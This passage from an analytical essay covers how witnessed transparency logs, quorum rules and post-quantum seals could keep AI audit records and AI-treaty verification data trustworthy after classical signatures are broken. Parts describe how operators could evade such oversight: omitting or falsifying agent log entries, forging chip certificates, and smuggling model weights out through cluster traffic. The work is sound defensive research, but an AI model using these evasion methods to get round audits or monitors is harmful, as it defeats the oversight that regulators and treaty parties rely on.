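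*root*₄ = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

*root*₈ = *H*(*root*₄, *H*(*H*(*h*₅, *h*₆), *H*(*h*₇, *h*₈)))

The 15:00 round goes like this:

1. The laboratory sends the witness the old size (four), the new signed checkpoint with *root*₈, and the hash that covers entries five to eight. That hash is the consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the laboratory's signature and confirms that the last checkpoint it countersigned for this log had four entries.
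3. It combines its own stored copy of *root*₄ with the proof and checks that the result is *root*₈.
4. It stores the new checkpoint.
5. It adds the time, countersigns the checkpoint and sends the countersignature back.

If the laboratory had altered the third entry after 14:00, it would have to find a hash collision to produce a valid proof connecting the new root to the witness's copy of *root*₄. Without a valid proof, the witness would refuse to countersign. Mih's draft tells witnesses to treat a failed proof as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry.

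The witness has to store the checkpoint before it replies. Otherwise it might crash after countersigning, lose its record of the checkpoint, and later accept a contradictory version.

The witness never receives the entries, and the proofs stay small. A proof for a log of all 876,480,000 attestation records would need about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

Witnessing leaves two gaps. Until the 15:00 round, the laboratory can keep two drafts of the past hour's entries and choose between them, so Mih forbids operators from presenting entries as witnessed before a checkpoint covers them. The laboratory could also register two logs under different names and have both witnessed, because the protocol identifies logs by name. Mih concedes that witnessing cannot show that an operator has only one log. A regulator should therefore specify in advance which log it will accept.

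The specification for countersignatures, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, allows two signature schemes, Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44, and recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. According to transparency.dev's post *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, the staging witnesses that Google's TrustFabric team uses to try out new software already return ML-DSA-44 countersignatures. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists keys of both kinds for its testing witness.

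Each countersignature on a checkpoint includes the time, so an ML-DSA-44 witness also provides a post-quantum timestamp, though not in the RFC 3161 format. Few timestamp authorities offer post-quantum tokens yet, so witnesses may be the laboratory's easiest source of an independent post-quantum timestamp.

### How many witnesses have to agree?

A single dishonest witness could countersign both versions of the log. A regulator can guard against this by naming *n* witnesses and accepting a checkpoint only if at least *q* of them have countersigned it.

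Two contradictory versions would need 2*q* countersignatures in total. With only *n* witnesses, at least 2*q* − *n* of them would have to countersign both versions, which an honest witness never does. The laboratory therefore cannot get both versions accepted if fewer than 2*q* − *n* witnesses are dishonest.

If three of five witnesses must countersign, 2*q* − *n* is 1, so one dishonest witness is enough to defeat the rule. The laboratory could show one version to the dishonest witness and two honest ones, and the other version to the same dishonest witness and the remaining two. Each version would get three countersignatures. If four of five must countersign, 2*q* − *n* is 3, so the rule still works with two dishonest witnesses.

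A stricter rule allows fewer witnesses to be offline. The last column below assumes that each witness is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that the laboratory runs 43,824 hourly rounds over five years.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Witnesses that can be offline | Rounds expected to fail in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
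| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | About 43 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | About 2,150 |

A failed round usually causes only a delay, because the next checkpoint covers the same entries. The delay does give the laboratory an extra hour to choose between drafts. For hourly rounds, requiring 4 of 5 witnesses to countersign looks like the best compromise, although two dishonest witnesses could still block the log by refusing.

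transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* says that a quorum guarantees that everyone sees the same log. This needs qualifying. Under a rule of 2 of 5, the laboratory could show one version to two witnesses and another to two others, and both would pass even if every witness were honest. Sigsum, a log design for signed checksums, states the necessary assumption openly, which is that no more than a threshold number of witnesses stop following the protocol. Everyone who checks the log also has to use the same list of witnesses. If a regulator and an insurer each trusted a separate group of five, the laboratory could show each group a different log.

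Several witnesses also help when a corrupt timestamp authority misdates a record by a few hours. If all five witnesses countersign and no more than two are dishonest, the median of their times must fall within the range of the honest witnesses' times.

### What survives the break

Anyone who can break Ed25519 can recover the witnesses' signing keys and countersign a false checkpoint dated 15:00 on 12 May 2027. The quorum rule then fails for Ed25519 countersignatures, because the forger doesn't need the honest witnesses to cooperate. In its post-quantum post, transparency.dev calls witnesses "useless" once their signatures are forgeable. That is true for a phone or browser that sees only the signatures, but a regulator can also ask the witnesses for any records they kept.

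In 2036 the regulator would ask each witness for the hash it stored in the 15:00 round, then recompute the root from the laboratory's archive. If the two match, the archive has the same entries that the laboratory committed to that afternoon. This comparison relies on the hash function, the honesty of the witness's staff, and nobody having altered the stored hash since 2027, but not on a signature. The evidence now rests mainly on the witness's testimony and safekeeping, so the regulator should ask who had access to the storage and how the witness protected it.

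A quantum computer cannot change a hash stored on a witness's disk, but it might help a forger gain access to the disk, for instance by forging the signature on a software update. Witnesses should therefore also keep an offline copy of their checkpoints. Five years of hourly checkpoints would fill about 880 printed pages, with 50 lines a page and each checkpoint's time, size and hash on a single line.

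The public protocol is not designed for dating records, since it requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint. Mih recommends keeping all of them, because someone who steals the log's signing key can sign new false checkpoints but cannot change those that witnesses already hold. If a witness has only the last checkpoint from December 2029, its hash fixes the contents and order of everything before it. The witness can therefore show that the 14:00 record was in the log by December 2029, but not that it was there by 15:00 on 12 May 2027. A regulator that uses public witnesses should arrange for somebody independent to store every checkpoint.

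Retained hashes can also settle disputes over conflicting checkpoints. According to the specification *tlog checkpoint*, a log must never sign two inconsistent checkpoints, so a pair of them is normally evidence of misconduct. Once classical signatures can be forged, an enemy could forge the second checkpoint to frame an honest laboratory, and a guilty laboratory could claim to have been framed. If four witnesses stored the hash from one checkpoint in 2027 and none stored the hash from the other, the regulator has good reason to believe that the laboratory committed to the first.

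Post-quantum countersignatures avoid much of this trouble, and an archive can protect classical ones by adding a post-quantum timestamp before the break. Requiring every record to be in a witnessed log also makes forgery easier to notice. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, a proposal to add ML-DSA-65 to Sigstore's log, Hayden-IO points out that anyone using a recovered signing key would still have to log the forged signature, where others could discover it. Someone who forged a 2027 record in 2036 could only add it at the end of the laboratory's log, after the records from 2035.

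### What witnesses cannot see

Several recent proposals for AI audit records include witnesses. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that packages the record of an AI agent's run, timestamps it and adds it to a log whose checkpoints several witnesses countersign. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) grades records of AI decisions "Witnessed" if an independent party has signed the latest hash in their chain. The signature shows that nobody has cut off entries covered by that hash.

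Neither proposal treats witnessing as evidence that an entry is true. If the laboratory logs a pass for a test the model failed, the witnesses will still countersign the entry.

A witness also can't tell whether the laboratory left something out before it sent the hash. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the laboratory carries out two training runs and logs both. In the second, it also carries out a third run that breaks the rules, and doesn't log it. The entries, signatures, checkpoints and countersignatures can be the same in both histories. A checker who sees only these has to reach the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "nothing is missing" would be wrong in the second.

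The proof assumes that nobody else recorded the third run. Zhao proposes a second record that the operator does not write, such as a mail gateway's list of the emails an AI agent sent. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

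Records can be incomplete even if nobody is cheating. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have produced, because the software does not yet record some types of event.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) tries to build the second record into the log. Each participating outside service signs a receipt for what an AI agent did, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a witnessed log. The agent's operator cannot forge a receipt without the service's key. But an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service might help the operator lie. The log could also return only ten of its twenty receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. Figuera writes that no services have adopted the system.

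The regulator could create a second record for the laboratory's chips by sending the hourly challenges itself. It would then know how many answers to expect and would notice if one was missing. Training runs are harder to cover, though a cloud provider's bills could show when the laboratory was using rented machines.

These designs also need stronger signatures if their records are to stay trustworthy after classical signatures are broken. AIREP currently accepts only Ed25519, and Figuera's services also sign with it. NovaFabric uses Ed25519 and ECDSA P-256 but has a way to add ML-DSA. Seyedkazemi Ardebili wants checkers to set their own list of acceptable schemes rather than take it from the record.

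### Are the witnesses really independent?

The quorum rule is based on the number of witnesses, but the number of separate owners matters more. Suppose one company owns two of the five witnesses and colludes with the laboratory. The 3 of 5 rule then fails, while 4 of 5 still works as long as the other three witnesses are honest. If the company owns three, 4 of 5 fails as well.

transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices that separate custodians look after. Yet it counts them as one "reputational unit", because the TrustFabric team operates the network behind them. The custodians make it harder to interfere with all 15 devices physically, and the team publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it. But a regulator worried about a fault or a dishonest decision at TrustFabric should count the whole network as one witness.

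To count a witness as independent, AIREP sensibly requires that the witness and the operator have different identities and different keys, and that the checker has explicitly accepted the witness as independent. Abak notes that different keys alone prove little, since one person can hold several. Mih adds that a witness run by the log's own operator is just a replica. For undisclosed connections, a regulator could borrow a rule from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026), which proposes a method for grading audits of AI agents. If an auditor won't disclose what its systems are built on, the method gives it no credit for independence on that point. A witness that won't disclose its owners should be treated the same way.

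Witnesses with separate owners can still collude, especially if the laboratory pays them all. The best witnesses are parties that would lose something if the laboratory cheated, such as a competitor, an insurer, or a rival state under a treaty.

### Witnesses that shut down

An archive may need its witnesses ten years later, but the operators of today's public witnesses make few promises that far ahead. Google says it may withdraw or reset its development witnesses without notice. It runs its staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and is still preparing a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a service with monitoring but no staff on call. The company plans to keep it running for the foreseeable future. IPng Networks promises to support its testing witness until 21 December 2029, almost seven years before the regulator in the example asks about the 14:00 record.

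Suppose the rule required four of five witnesses, and two have closed by 2036. The other three all hold the same hash for the 15:00 round. If no more than two of the original five were dishonest or had their storage altered, at least one of the three matching hashes is genuine. The regulator can then rule out a forgery made after the break, but it can't rule out a second version from 2027 that the closed witnesses saw. To avoid this uncertainty, the regulator could require each witness to hand its stored checkpoints to a named successor before it closes.

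### What does a witness learn?

Witnesses would learn very little about what a laboratory's records contain, because they receive only hashes, the size of the log and the times of its checkpoints. But the size can be sensitive. If a log of attestation records grows by 20,000 entries an hour and each chip makes one record an hour, a witness can work out that the laboratory has 20,000 chips. Mih suggests adding filler entries to disguise the true number, but the regulator would then need a private way to tell filler from real records.

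Individual hashes can also reveal information because, as Abak warns, someone can test guesses against the hash of a predictable message. If an entry contains only a known test name, a known date and the word "pass" or "fail", anyone who obtains its hash can compute the hashes of both versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this as long as the laboratory keeps the number secret. The laboratory also needs to save the number for later checks.

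Encrypted receipts carry a greater risk. Figuera's system encrypts them with a method based on X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, and puts them in a public log. This exposes them to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone copies the encrypted receipts now to decrypt them if the encryption is later broken. The receipts contain hashes of what the agent sent and received, but they also state the type of each action, when it happened and whether it succeeded.

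## What does this mean for records that verify an AI treaty?

A rival state makes a good witness because it loses if the laboratory cheats, but under a treaty the rival might also be the forger. It may have a quantum computer programme and an intelligence service that would keep any break of the signature scheme secret. It has no police powers over the laboratory's staff, so it relies more than a domestic regulator on records that the other side helped to make.

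### The records a treaty would rest on

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: confirming that a state's declared computing was what the state said it was, and confirming that there was no undeclared computing, on known chips or in hidden data centres. The paper considers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, and describes six largely independent ways to check it. Three collect technical data through security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

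The technical methods produce files that someone may need years later. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, suggest that a data centre keep a registry of what its chips do. If checks confirm the registry, the operator can argue that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a treaty bans any run that uses 5,000 chips for three months. Such a run would take 10.95 million chip-hours, or 6.25% of the 175.2 million that the fictional laboratory's 20,000 chips supply in a year. To show that it did not carry out a banned run, the laboratory has to account for more than 93.75% of its chip-hours. If a break of the signature scheme left it without evidence for a tenth of them, it could not show this, even if all its records were true.

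Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms for controlling or monitoring AI hardware. One is a registry that gives every advanced chip an identifier and tracks the chip from the factory to its destruction. In another, which Ansari takes from earlier work by Shavit, a chip's firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and hashes it. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifying side trusts.

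*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the traffic instead, using network taps that hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

| Record | What it would show | Its value after the break, if nobody sealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips a state held, and where | Inspectors can still count surviving chips, but not scrapped ones |
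| Registry of declared runs | What the chips did | The operator can rewrite it |
| Workload certificate signed by a chip | What work the chip ran | Anyone who recovers the key can write one |
| Hashes of weight snapshots | The stages of a training run | They still fit the weights, but do not date them |
| Traffic hashes held by the other side | What entered and left the data centre | It survives, if the other side kept its copy safe |

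### What the proposals say about forged signatures

Scher and Thiergart discuss a closely related problem with verifying a chip's location. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering servers around the world quickly enough. They call the protection of its private key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They are describing a live check, but someone with the key could also backdate a location record to 2027, and a quantum computer would recover the key without anyone opening the chip. Baker and colleagues also warn that untrusted suppliers could compromise chips' built-in security features and that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

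Ansari mentions quantum computing as a long-term threat to cryptography only once, in a list of attacks on proposed off-switches inside chips, and does not consider how broken cryptography would affect records already signed. Ansari also reports a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

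The break weakens Ansari's argument that treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. A state could open and probe a few of its own chips, but doing so to thousands would be implausibly expensive. Someone who computes a signing key from a public key leaves no marks on any chip, and recovering the maker's root key would let them forge records for all of the chips at once.

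Ansari cites estimates that the necessary chip features will take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty could therefore start relying on them sometime between about 2032 and 2034, after the provisional cut-off date of 31 December 2031 for P-384 signatures. Ansari describes one off-switch design that checks its licences with ECDSA and has the public keys hardwired into read-only memory. If makers handled treaty records the same way, verifiers would stop accepting the signatures at about the time the chips became common. Makers should include post-quantum signatures in these designs from the start.

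The traffic-hashing proposal avoids much of the forgery problem, though apparently it wasn't designed to. The verifying state receives the hashes over a dedicated fibre link as the taps compute them. A passive splitter gives the inspected state a copy, so it can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Both states can record the time of each hash. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself. If the verifying state later challenges a hash, the inspected state has to send the matching data to a secure facility that replays the computation.

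Each side has its own list of hashes, which can serve as evidence without a signature. A quantum computer can't change a list in the other side's vault. But if the two lists differ in 2036, a third state has no obvious way to tell which side altered its list.

The design is also still only a proposal, and it has gaps unrelated to signatures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide up to 40 megabits a second in the outputs of a 200,000-GPU cluster, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

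### Simmons and the seismometers

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem with seismometer data. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, one country (the monitor) would collect data from instruments inside another (the host). The monitor feared that the host would alter the data to hide an explosion, while the host feared that the instruments would transmit something besides seismic readings.

Gustavus Simmons worked on authenticating treaty-monitoring messages at Sandia, a US national laboratory. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) explains the problem with a shared secret key, which both creates and checks a message's authentication code. The host wants to inspect each message before it leaves the country, but if it has the key by then, it can also forge messages. The monitor therefore had to withhold the key until each exchange was over, and the host had to trust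 the monitor until then.

Public-key methods removed the need for that trust. The instrument keeps the signing key, and the host gets the public key in advance, so the host can check messages but not forge them.

Under a shared key, the monitor can write a message that looks as if it came from the instrument. If the monitor then accuses the host of a nuclear test, other countries can't tell whether the data are real. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) assumes that host and monitor are both deceitful. Its solution joins two or more authentication channels, with each party contributing one. Each party has to trust only its own part, data can be forged undetected only if all the parties collude, and an outside arbiter can be persuaded that the data are authentic. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons considered this a complete technical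 solution.

If the channels use classical signatures, a quantum break removes their protection against forgery. Anyone who can carry out the attack can compute the signing key from the public key, so they can forge any message they can check, just as with a shared key. Joining two channels doesn't help, because a state that can recover one key can recover the other.

In the older arrangement, the host could forge messages from a finished exchange once the monitor had given it the key. This did not fool the monitor, which had checked the real message while the host still lacked the key, but the monitor could not prove to anyone else which version was real. Once the signature scheme is broken, the same is true of every classically signed treaty record that nobody sealed.

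Shared-key codes would stay secure if quantum computers broke classical signatures, but they let the sender deny sending a message. *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin's poster at the test-ban organisation's 2025 conference, compares the codes with signatures for the tablets that on-site inspectors carry. Signatures prevent denial, but only post-quantum ones also resist quantum attack. The poster recommends codes for bulk data and signatures for critical evidence.

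An AI treaty could use both secret-key codes and post-quantum signatures. Suppose a monitoring device held a separate secret key for each of ten member states and attached ten 32-byte codes to every record. Each state could check that the record was genuine, even after classical signatures were broken, provided the host had not extracted that state's key from the device. But the state could not prove this to the other nine, so the device would also need to attach a post-quantum signature.

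The host's fear of hidden messages was also justified. Simmons showed that in some signature schemes, the random number used for signing can carry a secret message to anyone who knows the signing key. ECDSA uses a random number in a similar way. A state might therefore refuse to let a foreign device sign anything in its data centres but agree to let it send hashes, which have no random number for the sender to choose.

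### How the test-ban organisation signs its data

In 1996, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, from the same year, also recommended tamper protection and short-term data storage at the stations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) now has 306 certified facilities that monitor for explosions or sample the air for radioactive material.

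Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how monitoring stations sign their data. A security token at the station generates the key pair, and the CTBTO certifies the public key. The station attaches signatures to its data, and the International Data Centre and the member states' own centres check the signatures. If a signature fails, the International Data Centre does not use the data to detect events.

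The CTBTO has already had to replace one signature scheme. According to Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, it adopted DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, in 1999, with keys of up to 1,024 bits and the hash function SHA-1. It later judged the key length and hash function too weak and planned a staged move to ECDSA. Its standard station software was tested with ECDSA at several stations in 2018, 19 years after it adopted DSA. Its April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, still taught station staff to generate key pairs and request certificates.

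The oldest signatures are therefore inadequate by the organisation's own standards, and a quantum computer could forge the newer ones. Neither Sandia nor Miljanovic and colleagues mention sealing the older data again. *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO* (Sudakov, Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes a primary computer centre in Vienna and a two-month pilot of a backup site. The paper is concerned with disasters rather than forgery, but a second site would help against both. The data sent to member states also gives some protection, if those states keep it.

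Sandia lists comparison with the rest of the network as a separate check on a seismic station's data. A large explosion shakes many instruments, so someone faking a 2003 explosion would have to alter the records of many stations, and probably those of university seismologists as well. A training run leaves much less evidence. Its power use shows that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing. AI records therefore need seals more than seismic records do.

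### When one state breaks the signatures first

Suppose states A and B agree in 2027 not to train models above a certain size, and each collects workload certificates signed by the other's chips. The support of a neutral state, C, will decide whether other countries impose sanctions. In 2031, A secretly learns to recover P-384 signing keys.

In 2032, A publishes a certificate dated 2028 as evidence that B's laboratory carried out a forbidden run. B's archive contains no such certificate, and B's investigators find no trace of the run. B can be fairly sure that the certificate is false, though its own laboratory might have deceived it. C sees a valid signature and B's denial, as it would if B were guilty.

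But the forgery is risky for A. If B sees a valid signature on a certificate it knows is false, it can infer that somebody has either stolen a key or broken the signature scheme. B might then replace all its classical cryptography, including any encryption that A was secretly reading. A would probably forge a certificate only in a dispute that mattered more to it than the intelligence it could lose.

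Now suppose that A broke the rules. A certificate that B collected from A's chips in 2028 looked harmless, but in 2033 B's analysts realise that it belonged to a forbidden run. A replies that B forged it. A then has to convince C that B could have done so, and the surest way is to demonstrate a forgery, which reveals A's secret ability to break the signatures.

A therefore can't get the full benefit of both attacks at once, because repudiation works only after other countries stop trusting the old signatures that fabrication relies on. A could fabricate a certificate first and reveal the break later. The revelation would discredit the fabricated certificate too, but C might already have imposed sanctions on B by then.

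| Situation in 2033 | What B knows from its own copies | What B can show C |
|---|---|---|
| A has published a false certificate against B | Its archive has no such record | Little, unless C can find out when the certificate first existed |
| A disowns a true certificate | The certificate arrived in 2028 | A valid signature that B might have forged |
| A disowns a true certificate, and C received its hash in 2028 | The certificate arrived in 2028 | That the certificate existed in 2028 |
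| A has rewritten its own registry | The registry no longer matches B's saved hashes | That two lists differ |

B's own knowledge still matters, because B can leave the treaty or confront A in private without convincing anyone else. That may be enough for an agreement between two powers that mainly watch each other, but not if B needs allies, a treaty body or its own parliament to believe its claims.

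A state can also disown its signed records without having found a way to forge signatures. If the US accused a rival on the basis of the rival's own signed records, the rival could already claim that the US had learned to forge them from the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. That claim would be weak for P-384 records from 2026, since nobody has shown that P-384 is affected, but a treaty should not leave each state to judge the claim alone.

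### Exchanging hashes while the records are new

The first term of a durable treaty would require each state to combine its new records into a hash tree every hour and give the root to all other members. The roots would take up almost no space. In the example that Cankaya and colleagues use to estimate storage, 100,000 GPUs send 200 million network frames a second, and each frame is hashed. An hour of traffic produces 720 billion hashes, but one 32-byte root can cover them all, and proving that any single frame is included takes only 40 hashes.

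Giving a root to several states works well against repudiation. If A gave them a root in 2028, it can't later deny the records under that root, because those states know who gave it to them, even if signatures have since become forgeable. Part of this could be done on paper. A SHA-384 hash is 96 characters long, so delegates at a monthly meeting could print one in the minutes and sign the minutes by hand. A treaty with only two members has no third party to hold the root, so the two should publish it or leave it with a neutral state.

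B's roots offer less protection against fabrication. If A forges a certificate for a run that B supposedly hid, the certificate will be missing from the records under B's roots. That doesn't prove the certificate is false, because B would also have left it out if B had really hidden the run.

A state that obtains evidence of a violation should therefore also have a duty to give the other members a hash of it immediately, even if it isn't ready to make an accusation. If the state adds a long random number to the evidence before hashing, the hash reveals nothing about the evidence or its source. If A says it has had a certificate since 2028 but nobody received a hash of it before 2032, C has good reason to be suspicious. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes a related idea for nuclear arms control, in which states commit to declarations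 before inspectors verify them in stages.

Real evidence will sometimes arrive late. For example, a whistleblower might leave a laboratory in 2032 with a genuine certificate from 2028. The treaty shouldn't exclude a record like this, but members should treat it like an unsigned document and look for other evidence.

### Keeping sealed archives in several states

The second term would require each state to seal its archive with post-quantum timestamps and place copies of the seals in several other countries. Other states could also hold complete copies of the laboratory's attestation records, because five years of them take up only 8.8 TB and reveal little about its models. No government is likely to send a rival the weights of its best model, even encrypted. For weights and traffic, the other states would hold hashes while the owner kept the contents.

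The contents of the records can take up a lot of storage. Cankaya and colleagues calculate, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that their 100,000-GPU cluster would generate 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packaging the data better could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

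The choice of custodians is partly political. Under the quorum rule for witnesses, allied states should count as one. Suppose the treaty names two custodians from A's alliance, two from B's and one neutral state, and requires four of the five to confirm each root. A's allies alone can't get two contradictory versions accepted, but they can block B's roots by refusing to confirm them. The treaty should require every custodian to store each root it receives, including any it refuses to confirm.

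### Setting the cut-off date and renewal duties in advance

The treaty should set the cut-off date before anyone knows whom it will favour. Once a dispute has begun, a state will argue for a late date if it has forged certificates and an early date if it wants to disown true records.

If the date is fixed at 31 December 2031 and a secret break occurs in March 2031, A has about nine months to forge records and get them sealed. The treaty could shorten that period by automatically making the date earlier when a public event shows that a break is closer. That event could be the solution of a problem in the public series of practice problems on small elliptic curves, since neither side controls the series. However, a state that keeps its progress secret would not trigger the change.

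Moving the date back over records members already accepted is more dangerous, because a guilty state could use it to escape. Such a change should require either a public demonstration of the break or a large majority of members. Even if A won such a vote, it would still have to explain the roots it had handed over in person.

The treaty also has to specify who renews the seals. If each state renews only its own, A can let the seal on an incriminating record lapse and disown the record later. Other custodians can renew the timestamps without A's help, but they can't replace a weakened hash function without the original records. If SHA-384 weakens in 2044, A will have to reopen its archive, and refusing should count as a treaty violation. Custodians should keep a member's hashes even after it withdraws, or a state could leave the treaty to disown its records.

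The CTBTO's experience also suggests setting a date for the move to post-quantum signatures, because a general promise to update the cryptography might take 19 years to carry out.

### Deciding who must prove what

Baker and colleagues note that a state might refuse to cooperate with an investigation. A treaty could presume that such a state has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. The same approach suits a missing record. If a state gave others a hash in 2028 and can't produce the matching file in 2033, it should have to explain why.

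But files also disappear by accident. The traffic archive above would fill 45,000 drives of 28 TB each. If 1% of them failed every year, the state would lose 450 drives' worth of data annually unless it kept spare copies. If the treaty forgave losses of up to 0.1% of the traffic, 1.26 of the 1,260 petabytes could go missing without penalty. That is enough for 630 copies of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, so a state could send a forbidden model abroad and blame a faulty drive for the missing record.

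Random challenges would probably miss a single copy of that model, which would be less than two parts in a million of the year's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records, but the same number would have about a 0.5% chance of finding the model copy. The treaty should therefore require a second copy of the archive instead of allowing losses. On the same pessimistic figures, this would cost another €22.5 million in drives for each year of traffic.

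Old signatures need a separate rule. A state that relies on a classical signature, whether to accuse another state or to defend itself, should have to show that the record existed before the cut-off date or, failing that, support it with other evidence. Under this rule, A's false certificate from 2032 fails because A can't show that it existed before that date. The true certificate from 2028 succeeds if B gave its hash to C at the time. If B didn't, the rule will let a guilty A escape unless B can find a witness or another trace of the run.

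### Do old records decide disputes between states?

One objection is that forgery matters little because governments judge compliance by intelligence and politics. Nuclear history partly supports this. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange data. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the two countries checked the data through physical inspections, satellite imagery and other intelligence.

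The test-ban disputes were political too. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that neither side had yet ratified the treaty and that the two sides later resolved the concerns. It finds no significant known violation of any test-ban treaty, with one possible exception.

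Politics can make a weakness in the evidence more damaging. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in US seismic monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. The uncertainties were real, but they did not justify that conclusion. A public break of P-384 would give opponents of an AI treaty a much easier argument, because anyone could then forge an unsealed certificate, and opponents would not need to show that anyone had done so.

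Intelligence is also a weaker substitute for records with AI than with nuclear weapons. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a new data centre, but not the model being trained inside the data centre. If a defector says that a forbidden run took place in 2028, investigators will want to compare the story with the chip registry and traffic hashes from that year. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and network-based methods until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. An early AI treaty would therefore rely mainly on people, and its signed records would be modest evidence even before the signatures can be forged. The case for sealing the records is that it costs very little and can't be done after that point.

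Satellite images may need the same protection. Mike Ounsworth's warning about root keys that nobody can replace included satellites. If a satellite or its ground station signs images with a classical scheme, a state that breaks the scheme could alter an image from 2028 to add or remove a data centre. Other satellites may have photographed the same place, and a large building is hard to hide from inspectors, so a false image is easier to expose than a false workload certificate. But an infrared image of a building's heat on one night in 2028 may have no duplicate, and inspectors can't measure that heat again in 2036. States that plan to rely on such images should exchange hashes of them too.
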